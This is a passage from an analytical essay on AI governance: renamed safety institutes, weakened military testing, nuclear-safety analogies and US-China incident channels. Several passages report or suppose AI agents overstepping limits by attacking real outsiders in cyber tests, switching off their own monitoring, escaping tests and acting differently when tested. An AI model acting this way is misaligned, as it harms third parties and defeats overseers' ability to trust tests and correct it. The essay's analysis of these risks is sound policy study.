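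People who hold this view expect talk of a race with China to weaken safety standards further. Because no public body has set safety thresholds for AI, the companies that build the systems judge what is safe enough, and they have money at stake. If losing the race would be a national disaster, or if advanced AI might threaten human survival, any delay for testing starts to look dangerous, and a few dozen extra failures seem acceptable by comparison. Outsiders would struggle to notice lower standards because companies keep their data private and armed forces classify how they use the systems. The lower standards could later spread to policing and power grids, since military and civilian engineers borrow from one another.

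Khlaaf and Myers West think the change in vocabulary made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that countries would win in AI by building things like reliable power plants, not through "hand-wringing about safety". But power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. Militaries want reliable weapons too, so politicians would find it harder to mock "safety" if people still associated the word with reliability.

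They say that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide what is acceptable. This somewhat oversimplifies the history, since an engineer, Starr, recommended the nuclear figures in their own example. Experts have always done more than measure, but nuclear regulators could at least reject Starr's numbers, and no public body has a comparable role for AI.

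### Whether standards have fallen

The paper shows a gap between how AI companies test models and how engineers test reactors, but its main claims are predictions. It does not show that any armed force had lowered a threshold, and according to the paper, there were not yet any agreed AI thresholds to lower.

Its closest evidence of harm comes from Gaza. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models were known to be weak in Arabic. The forces also estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. Israel has denied allegations about Lavender, one of its AI targeting systems. Even if all the accounts are accurate, Khlaaf and Myers West do not trace the decisions to an AI company's safety framework or to a testing institute.

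The prediction looked stronger nine months later. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not written into law. He also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for thousands of realistic trials.

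Hegseth set no failure rate, so the memo does not prove that a numerical standard fell, and he did not cite an AI safety institute in support. But he was openly willing to accept more risk for speed, and gave a military race as the reason. His wording also fits the complaint about vocabulary, because he weighed speed against "imperfect alignment" rather than against the number of people a faulty system might kill.

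An American strike on a school in Iran illustrates the harm that weaker safety standards could allow. According to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, an AI algorithm reportedly chose the target from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing the strike missed the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission considers the strike a potential war crime. The allegation does not establish that anyone had relaxed a standard, and old data can mislead human analysts too, but a test of the algorithm under realistic conditions would include such data.

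Nuclear power itself provides the clearest example of race rhetoric bearing on a numerical standard. AI companies want more electricity for their data centres. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a group of presidential orders from May 2025, one of which included the phrase "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". In another, the president gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. He also criticised the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and the related rule that operators must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

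Most international bodies still prefer the model to the alternatives, but some scientists think it exaggerates the danger of low doses, and the evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is fairly weak. A government could therefore have legitimate reasons to review the limits. Telling the regulator to consult the Defense and Energy departments about them is harder to defend, because both departments want reactors built quickly.

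### The reply from the institutes' side

The UK institute can answer that it never declared any system safe, since its founders set no pass mark for its evaluations. In advice on outside testing, the AI Security Institute said the science was "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. This is a good answer to the charge of false assurance, as long as ministers and suppliers do not quote its tests as approvals. It doesn't help an army that still has to decide whether to use a system.

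The institute also engaged with safety engineers more than its critics imply. At a conference it held in November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) drew lessons from aircraft flight control in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the same two engineers to support their own argument. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* ties each safety case to "a given context", much as Khlaaf and Myers West would.

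But the template helps a developer argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyber attacks, which is different from arguing that a working system fails less than once in a thousand uses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power. That record is less reassuring if AI safety cases leave out the specific systems and targets that the older cases had.

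Defenders could add that a failure rate for a general-purpose model would be mostly guesswork. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that a 1975 American study tried to calculate the chance of a severe reactor accident from poor data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. Regulators had backed away from the study by early 1979. Then Three Mile Island had the kind of accident that the study had ranked among the most probable. The estimates were rough, but they had identified the right danger, and other engineers could check and correct them.

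The critics were too dismissive of alignment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that works on defence, argues that a model can acquire the wrong objectives in training without any enemy involvement, and that the problem may worsen as models become more capable. This problem would also undermine the statistics that safety engineers rely on, because three thousand trials without a failure would be weak evidence of safety if a model can tell a trial from a battle and acts differently in each.

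Khlaaf and Myers West called such dangers speculative in April 2025. That view has been harder to defend since July 2026, when AI agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The institute has since published a study of the "alignment failures" involved. Khlaaf still puts more trust in conventional precautions. After a hack that reached data at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, she said that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this", according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. The UK institute's remedies after its accident, such as tighter limits on internet access, were largely the kind she recommends.

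### Independence and access

A tester can depend on the company that sells a system or on the ministry that buys it. In the statement, Khlaaf asked for independence from the sellers. The defence laboratory is on the buyer's side, and it has much of what a safety engineer needs, including knowledge of how soldiers would use a system and access to classified data. An institute with no defence links could hardly test a targeting system in context. A defence ministry also has good reason to want weapons that work, but it may want them by a certain date, and it can classify an embarrassing result.

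Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The office is meant to be both close to the military and independent of it. Its staff work inside the department with secret information, but by law the office reports directly to the secretary and to Congress.

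In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programmes it oversees later fell from 265 to 173. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and had to oversee weapons they did not know well. Staff told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended.

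The cuts are good evidence that independent checking has weakened in American defence, but poor evidence that AI was the cause, because they affected weapons of every kind. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth said they would save $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster.

Congress has resisted the cuts by passing a law that requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its website. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes separate efforts by senators to restrict the military use of AI. Britain plans to spend more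 than $6.6 billion on autonomous military systems by 2030, and Cole and Wilkinson want its government to make testing mandatory.

Government evaluators are also becoming less independent of the companies that sell AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the Pentagon, in its contracts, asks AI companies to forecast the dangers of their own future products. The companies probably know those products best, so the request is sensible if someone else checks the forecasts and decides how much danger to accept. The UK institute might be able to check them, but it is developing its advice on good practice with the industry. It also lacks the legal protection that the Pentagon's test office has, and even with that protection the office lost three-quarters of its civilian posts.

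## The view that AI governance is reversing the post-Chernobyl path

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that governments will accept less safe AI systems. A separate fear is that governments will stop telling one another what they know about the dangers. On this view, nuclear power moved from secrecy to shared technical work after 1986, and AI is now moving the opposite way. No single author appears to have made the whole argument, but one can assemble it from securitization theory and writing on AI governance:

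1. Governments began to cooperate on reactor safety once they treated accidents as a technical risk they shared.
2. The renamings move AI away from being a shared risk and towards being a national threat.
3. Governments cooperate less on a subject when they treat it as a national threat.
4. The renamings therefore make cooperation on AI harder.

Others have already defended parts of this argument. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says Britain played a leading role in that work and warns that its later change of policy has major implications for the rest of the world. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, says rivalry between governments restricts the flow of information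 and recommends copying several mechanisms used in the nuclear field.

The history of reactors supports the conclusion only by analogy. Even if a shared technical approach helped in 1986, showing that talk of threats does harm in 2026 would require separate evidence.

### What opened up nuclear safety

A change of framing was not enough to make governments cooperate on reactors. The IAEA had issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases of radiation in 1985, so its specialists already treated accidents as a shared technical problem. But governments were free to ignore the guidelines. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted treaties on much the same subjects.

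An accident was not enough to force disclosure either. When nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957, the Soviet government kept quiet for 32 years. It was more open in 1986 partly because Swedish instruments had detected the cloud from Chernobyl, so the government could not hide the accident. Soviet politics had also changed under Gorbachev, who was promoting *glasnost* and wanted better relations with the West. Another leader might have admitted to the explosion but refused to discuss the reactor.

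The technical framing probably mattered more afterwards. In Vienna, Soviet engineers could answer questions about steam and graphite without having to defend their system of government, and foreign engineers could press them without attacking it. Even so, the Soviet side left out the fault in the emergency rods.

So the accident and Soviet politics started the cooperation, and the framing helped it last. For AI, this suggests that renaming the institutes will not by itself end cooperation, and that a serious accident could revive it, whatever the institutes are called by then.

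### Whether the new names present AI as a threat

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish ordinary politics from Corry's two approaches, which treat an issue as a threat or as a risk. If an AI model could help someone design a virus, an official who sees a threat may ask for secrecy, while one who sees a risk may ask for precautions. In ordinary politics, officials weigh the danger against benefits such as faster vaccine research.

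"Security" in the British name could refer to either a threat or a risk. Neither the American name nor the Network's suggests an enemy. "Standards" and "innovation", in the American name, are common words in ordinary politics, and "measurement" and "science", in the Network's, suggest laboratory work.

Even the British change from "safety" to "security" is hard to see in Chinese, because *anquan* means both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) opens with the UK institute as an example of this problem and proposes translating "security" as *anbao* instead. Unless translators adopt that word, a Chinese official who reads the institute's name in translation may not notice that it changed.

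Observers who read the new British name in English also disagree about it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the institute's mandate narrowed from broad safety to national security, which left out the concerns of civil society. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the new mandate as broader because it covers both safety and security. The OECD is more accurate about most of the research, but the institute did lose its work on bias.

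Officials' other statements about AI are better evidence than the institutes' names. The American center's list of tasks includes testing the systems of "adversaries", which fits the description of a threat. But American officials were using such language years before the renamings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press by theme. A 2019 report by a national security commission referred to China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.7% of its coded passages and regulation 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the proportions were 1.6% and 20.3%.

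The two documents came from different administrations and different kinds of body, one of them a security commission, which would be expected to write about security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think both differences may matter, but they have too few texts to separate the effects. Either way, the American government talked about AI in more than one way well before it renamed its institute.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, published in May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu discussed the renamings together with the titles of the international AI summits. The titles went from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. Seth and Sankarapu see all these changes as moving in the same direction, away from treating pre-release checks for catastrophic risks as the main public concern, though they say each change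 had an independent cause.

That seems right. Kyle wanted a name that matched what he thought the public expected, Lutnick was attacking regulation, and the latest American name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Even without a common plan, the common direction is worth noticing, because governments under similar pressures may keep making similar choices. Seth and Sankarapu describe three such pressures on AI testing: the rush to release products, competition between countries, and the convenience of simple tests.

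But their finding supports only half of the claim about the names. "Action" and "Impact" do draw attention away from a shared danger, but towards economic benefits rather than an enemy. Governments also remained interested in rules. Seth and Sankarapu count 17 laws, guidelines and other measures that at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026. They also find that outside testers, including the UK institute, gained more voluntary access to models before release.

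The names are therefore better evidence that safety has become less prominent than that governments now see AI as a threat. The evidence that they see it as a threat comes from 2026, when the American government classified some cyber tests and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

### How threat framing could narrow cooperation

Threat framing hinders the sharing of safety findings between countries most directly through classification. Suppose an American agency finds that an unusual series of commands makes a popular AI agent switch off its own monitoring. If the finding is unclassified, the agency can send it to Japan's institute, whose staff can repeat the test and try it on other models. If it is classified, the agency has to find Japanese officials with the right clearance and agree on how they will handle the information. It may also remove the details needed to reproduce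 the result. A country without a suitable agreement would probably not receive the finding at all.

Secrecy does not always protect much. Hatz describes research on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, which Soviet spies penetrated despite tight security. Other work in her review found that secrecy can worsen an organisation's own decisions and damage the trust that cooperation needs.

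But complete openness would be reckless. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that joint safety research can advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. In the example of the AI agent, the American agency could tell every institute that the fault exists and how serious it is, but give the exact commands only to those who need them to fix it.

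A second obstacle is membership, because if officials think of a danger as coming from a rival, they will want to discuss it with their allies and exclude the rival. The World Internet Conference complains of "small cliques" that write rules and standards for themselves. This is a common phrase in Chinese diplomacy, and Beijing has an interest in moving the discussion to the United Nations, where it has more supporters. Still, the complaint has some basis. The report cites a United Nations finding that only seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven of the major AI governance initiatives it counted, and 118 took part in none.

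The Soviet Union joined the IAEA in 1957 and China in 1984, so the agency already included the main rivals when it produced the 1986 reactor safety treaties. The Network has never included China, but its founders left China out before the renaming, so the new name cannot be the reason. Ten governments that broadly trust one another can also probably share more information than 190 that do not.

Governments may also turn down a useful deal because a rival would gain more from it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this concern in a formula in 1988:

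U = V − k(W − V)

V is a country's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the country minds the gap between them. U is the overall value the country places on the deal. Suppose a joint method for finding faults in AI models is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. If the United States does not mind the gap, k is 0 and it values the deal at 4. If k is 1, it values the deal at 2. If k is 3, it values the deal at −2 and refuses it, even though the deal would have made Americans safer. Presenting AI as a contest for national survival raises k.

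American policy shows signs of this. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system of AI alerts, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this way of thinking turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. It found similar language in the advice that OpenAI, Google and Amazon gave the American government in 2025. These companies would benefit from lighter regulation, so they had their own reasons to talk about national security.

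But if both sides gain about equally, the size of k hardly matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, argues that some advances in safety give little competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety information that rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and ways of verifying what others are doing with AI may be suitable subjects for cooperation.

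The gains are hard to know beforehand. A better method for finding faults could also let a company release its next model sooner. One study in Hatz's review found that investing in safety can even increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems faster.

Finally, scientists may lose a neutral place to talk. A Chinese researcher might discuss a failed test with a foreign university laboratory or standards agency, but she would have more reason to hesitate if the foreign institute worked closely with an intelligence service, and her own government might forbid the discussion. In 1987, Soviet experts could confirm the effect of the emergency rods because they and their foreign colleagues were still meeting as engineers.

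This has not happened on a large scale in AI. The Singapore meeting took place in 2026, after most of the renamings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the Singapore scientists say is backed by 29 governments, has a foreword by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who promises to strengthen scientific collaboration and names the AI Security Institute among the bodies involved. But scientists at such meetings mostly discuss published evidence and research priorities. An institute that found a dangerous fault in an unreleased model would need a more private channel.

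### What kind of threat governments have in mind

None of these effects is inevitable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think much depends on what officials believe the threat to be. If the threat is a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or an AI system nobody can control, a government that protects itself also protects its neighbours. If it is another country getting ahead, each government has a reason to hurry and share less. They cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who concluded that rivalry between great powers is the main reason past attempts to unite governments against dangers to all humanity have failed.

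The claim that governments cooperate less on national threats is therefore too broad. It holds better when the supposed threat is a rival, and even then rivalry may limit cooperation without preventing it. China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, although the American center had been warning about Chinese models for months. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree on what to call the subject. In the statements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents".

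Even where threat framing limits cooperation, the new names may not be the cause. Two governments that distrust each other may choose tougher names for their institutes and also share less. If distrust causes both, restoring the word "safety" would change little.

A name could still have a small effect. An official in a non-aligned country may find it harder to justify working with a foreign "security" institute than with a "safety" institute. The Network's new name, by contrast, may have made it easier for the United States to stay. Lutnick distrusted the language of safety, but an administration that wants to dominate international standards has little reason to object to "measurement". After the name changed, NIST announced a list of testing practices that the Network's members had published together.

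### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many critics think nuclear power and AI are too different for the comparison to be very useful. Hatz replies that the differences are useful, since they show which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them for AI. Most of the works she reviewed concern weapons, strategy and international institutions. Research that draws on the regulation of power plants is fairly new, so the objections need some adjusting before they apply to comparisons with reactor accidents.

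Private companies build the leading AI models, so the American government cannot promise to share information that OpenAI or Anthropic has not given it. The Soviet government, by contrast, controlled the evidence when it promised to explain the Chernobyl accident, because one of its ministries had designed the reactor.

Private ownership did not prevent cooperation on reactors, however. A private company ran the plant at Three Mile Island. Governments that join the notification treaty can require plant operators by law to report accidents, and can then inform other countries. Governments could do the same for AI. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have similar rules. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the American institute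 changed its name. California has since passed a law requiring developers to report serious incidents within a short period. The objection shows that governments need domestic rules before they can make useful promises to one another, and most don't have them yet.

**AI changes too quickly for treaties.** A reactor may run for forty years, so a fault that engineers describe today will probably still matter in a decade. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. At that pace, a company would release about 18 models in the roughly three years between review meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

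Reviews of particular models on that schedule would be nearly useless. But the notification treaty took only five months to negotiate, and it covers a kind of event rather than a kind of reactor. A duty to report that an AI agent had escaped from a test would still make sense for next year's models. Governments could also review one another's procedures, such as the rules on who may pause a dangerous test, because these change more slowly than the models.

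**There is no agreed measure of AI failure.** Radiation has units, so a laboratory in Finland can check a reading from Sweden, but no instrument measures how far a model has escaped human control, and experts still disagree about how serious the danger is. The number of AI incidents in one OECD database rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference. That total includes problems as different as privacy breaches and attacks on computer systems, so it does little to help a government decide which events other governments need to know about.

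Nuclear experts did not have a common scale for accidents in 1986 either. In 1990, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. By then, the notification treaty had been in force for more than three years, though it defined the accidents it covered rather loosely. The World Internet Conference proposes a similar scale for AI. Until one exists, governments could agree on a short list of reportable events, such as an AI agent attacking outsiders without instructions. By mid-November, the United States and China had not published any thresholds for their channel or said who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

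Detection is harder to solve. Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident without Soviet permission, but if a model escapes its restrictions inside a company's own network, foreign governments may never find out. Some researchers in Hatz's review suggest monitoring the advanced chips that AI needs, because inspectors can count them. Counting chips could reveal that a company was training a very large model, but not that the model had misbehaved.

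**The same AI model has civil and military uses.** Governments could open nuclear power stations to foreign inspectors while keeping their bomb factories closed. A model that helps a bank repair its software may also help an army attack someone else's, and explaining why the model failed could reveal what it can do. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China that found that sharing safety information takes more trust when the technology is more complex, because each side risks exposing its secrets.

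The civil and military sides of nuclear power partly overlapped. The RBMK reactor came from the ministry that built Soviet bombs, and the notification treaty covers reactors on naval submarines. A government can report a leak from a submarine without handing over the submarine's plans. It could likewise report that an AI agent had attacked a hospital by mistake, and say how to stop it, without releasing the model's weights.

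This works for warnings but less well for investigations. Independent experts found what was missing from the Soviet account because they had figures on power, water and rod positions. The AI equivalent would be detailed records of what the model did, which might well include the attack methods a government most wants to hide. This objection weakens the comparison more than the other three do.

### The two paths compared

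| Feature | Reactors after 1986 | AI in December 2026 | Direction of AI compared with reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by outsiders | Instruments abroad can detect a large release | Outsiders may notice an attack on their own systems, but not a failure inside a company | Little movement |
| Duty to report accidents | A treaty requires prompt notice of certain accidents | No equivalent treaty; China and the United States have agreed on a channel | A small step the same way |
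| Data for independent experts | Partial in 1986, much fuller by 1992 | Britain published a technical report on its own accident; the United States classifies some cyber tests | Mixed in Britain, opposite in the United States |
| Governments questioning one another | Regular peer review since the 1990s | The Network shares testing methods but does not review its members | A small step the same way |
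| Operators sharing faults | A worldwide association since 1989 | No worldwide association that inspects developers | Little movement |
| Weapons | Largely outside the shared system | Armed forces and civilians can use the same models | Harder to separate |
| Security | Separate treaties, alongside those on safety | The same institutes often deal with both | Partly opposite |

The word "opposite" accurately describes some American decisions. Since June 2026, officials have classified tests of a kind that the center used to publish, and have let the public see fewer of its findings about AI models. In the years after 1986, by contrast, Soviet citizens and foreign engineers learned more about reactors.

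"Reversing" is the wrong word for the UK institute, which still publishes research on loss of control and disclosed its own accident within a week of discovering it. It is also wrong for the talks between China and the United States. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But even a loosely defined channel for incidents is closer to the notification treaty than anything the two governments had before.

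AI governance has mostly not started on the post-Chernobyl path, so it cannot be reversing that path as a whole, although the United States has recently taken a few steps away from it. AI has never had a treaty on accidents or a system of peer review between countries, and companies were keeping many of their methods secret before any institute changed its name.

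## The view that security framing can help rivals cooperate

Fear has brought rivals together, though governments that see AI as a threat may also tell one another less about it. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following August they had agreed on a direct line between their capitals and a partial ban on nuclear tests, even though each still regarded the other as its main enemy. On this view, governments can call AI a security matter and still cooperate on it. Calling it that may even help, because it wins support at home for the people who test AI systems.

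### Support at home

A testing body needs funding and political support. In 2025, the American vice-president and commerce secretary were both hostile to the language of safety. Officials who wanted to test whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent were more likely to keep their jobs if they described the work as national security.

The American center survived. The House bill that would establish it in law and put "security" in its name has supporters from both parties. Senator Budd also relied partly on a security argument when he asked the White House to let the center publish again.

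Congress allowed the center no more money for 2026 than for 2024, when its name still included "safety". The security label did not protect the center's directors either, and it gave stronger agencies a claim to the center's work. Once cyber tests of AI models became a matter of national security, the National Security Agency was a more obvious choice to run them than a standards agency. The label probably helped the testing to continue, but not always at the same agency or in public.

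### Sharing nuclear locks with an enemy

*Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how rival countries cooperate by transferring nuclear safety and security technology. One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. A country has a selfish reason to want its enemy to have these locks. The United States had one during the Cold War because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission would have killed Americans.

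In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding's study in their paper on AI cooperation, say this was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

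Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the weapon, so explaining them fully could reveal part of its design. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared disclosing too much about American warheads. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its arsenal, but kept its own advanced locks secret.

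Russia received much more help. During the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on warhead safety and the protection of nuclear material. Some of their scientists already knew one another from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

Ding's explanation is that complex technology takes more trust to share. An engineer can describe a simple lock in an afternoon, but to help with a complicated one, she may have to work with foreign colleagues for months and judge each day what she can safely tell them. American and Russian scientists had begun to build that trust, while American and Chinese scientists had much less of it.

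With so few cases, other explanations are possible. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and no longer treated the United States as an enemy, which would have made cooperation easier whatever its scientists thought of their American colleagues. But the comparison counts against the simplest version of the security argument, that fear of a threat is enough to make rivals cooperate. American officials had reason to fear a stolen or unauthorised weapon in all four countries, yet they shared far more with some than with others. They had a motive to help, but they also needed a way to do it without exposing their own secrets.

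### Inspections under the START treaties

Arms control shows how much two enemies can cooperate when they solve that problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five sets of security arrangements for lessons for AI, including the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The first treaty came into force in 1994. The latest, New START, came into force in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads.

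Neither government had to take the other's word. Each monitored the other's forces by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Under the first treaty, inspectors could make routine visits and go to suspicious sites at short notice. At certain factories they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile. New START dropped permanent monitoring at missile factories and relied more on periodic visits and data exchanges.

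A joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts met to settle the two sides' disagreements about the rules. It decided only by consensus and kept its discussions confidential. The inspections went on for about 25 years, apart from a gap between the two treaties.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped for reasons that had little to do with counting missiles. The United States and Russia paused visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026.

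This is the best historical evidence for the security view, because nobody had to pretend that the two countries were friends or that missiles were harmless. It applies only partly to AI, because missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, while a company can copy a model's weights onto a few disks.

### AI work that rivals could share

The United States and China therefore need to find the AI equivalent of an early nuclear lock, something that would make both countries safer and that neither would mind explaining to the other. Bucknall and colleagues asked the same four questions about each of four kinds of technical work.

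If American and Chinese researchers worked together on a method for detecting when an AI agent is lying, the project could create four risks. The method might make models everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It might help one country more than the other, so that the country behind catches up. The researchers might have to reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid if they test the agent on one. A dishonest partner might also use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in the shared software.

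Bucknall and colleagues judged that work on verification methods and shared protocols (written procedures and good practice) carries less risk than the other kinds of work. They compared only the risks and left others to assess how much each kind of cooperation would achieve.

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Checking whether a company trained a model on a dataset it has already named is much less intrusive than discovering what data it used. Similarly, two governments might agree to declare their largest training runs and then develop a device that confirms how much computing power each run used. An inspector would learn whether the declaration was true, but nothing about what the model could do.

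The paper's model for this is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each country could see roughly what the others had agreed to show.

Verification has its own risks. An inspector inside a data centre might learn how its owner protects it. A government that helps design the checking device could build in a flaw that would let that government cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. A more basic difficulty is that the technology for checking how companies use their chips is at an early stage, and it would have to withstand deliberate tampering.

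Protocols are easier still to discuss, because the two sides would mostly be writing down what both already know. Agreeing on who should be able to stop a dangerous test doesn't require access to a model. Leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments, as Western ones have, so there are documents to compare. The two countries could also agree on what an "AI incident" is, how serious one must be to require a report, and who should receive the report. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries, and officials could weaken the science to reach an agreement.

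Shared infrastructure is riskier, since computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. The risk of cooperating on evaluation depends on the test. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's full abilities, and the same techniques can improve the model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later put the instruction into some of their products. Tests of cyber attacks may also require secret knowledge. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers.

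That ranking is a problem for this view, because an institute that concentrates on weapons and cyber attacks is focusing on the tests that are riskiest to share with a rival. Bias, which British ministers removed from their institute's remit, is one of the easier subjects to cooperate on. However, verification is also security work, as it was under the START arms control treaties, and a government that distrusts its rival has the strongest reason to fund it.

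### What China and the United States put in writing

Chinese and American researchers already work together a good deal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety research. The two governments have done much less together. They held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

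The next step came during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Economic officials had prepared for it in New York by discussing early warnings and the sharing of information about AI risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

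Each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two countries would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

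The American version is almost identical, but it has the next exchange taking place "by" November, where the Chinese one has "in" November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese text does not use. Since the two governments published different accounts of what they had agreed to call the subject, they could also come to differ over what counts as an incident.

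Both sides had security reasons to talk. Berkowitz notes that Trump had described beating China as what mattered most in AI, and that some people compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Yet the Chinese text keeps the AI channel separate from the armed forces. A planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication appears after the numbered list.

By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the alert channel as still under development and meant for serious incidents involving each country's models. The governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this would be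 fairly safe if officials kept to general procedures, but much less safe if they exchanged methods for drawing out dangerous abilities.

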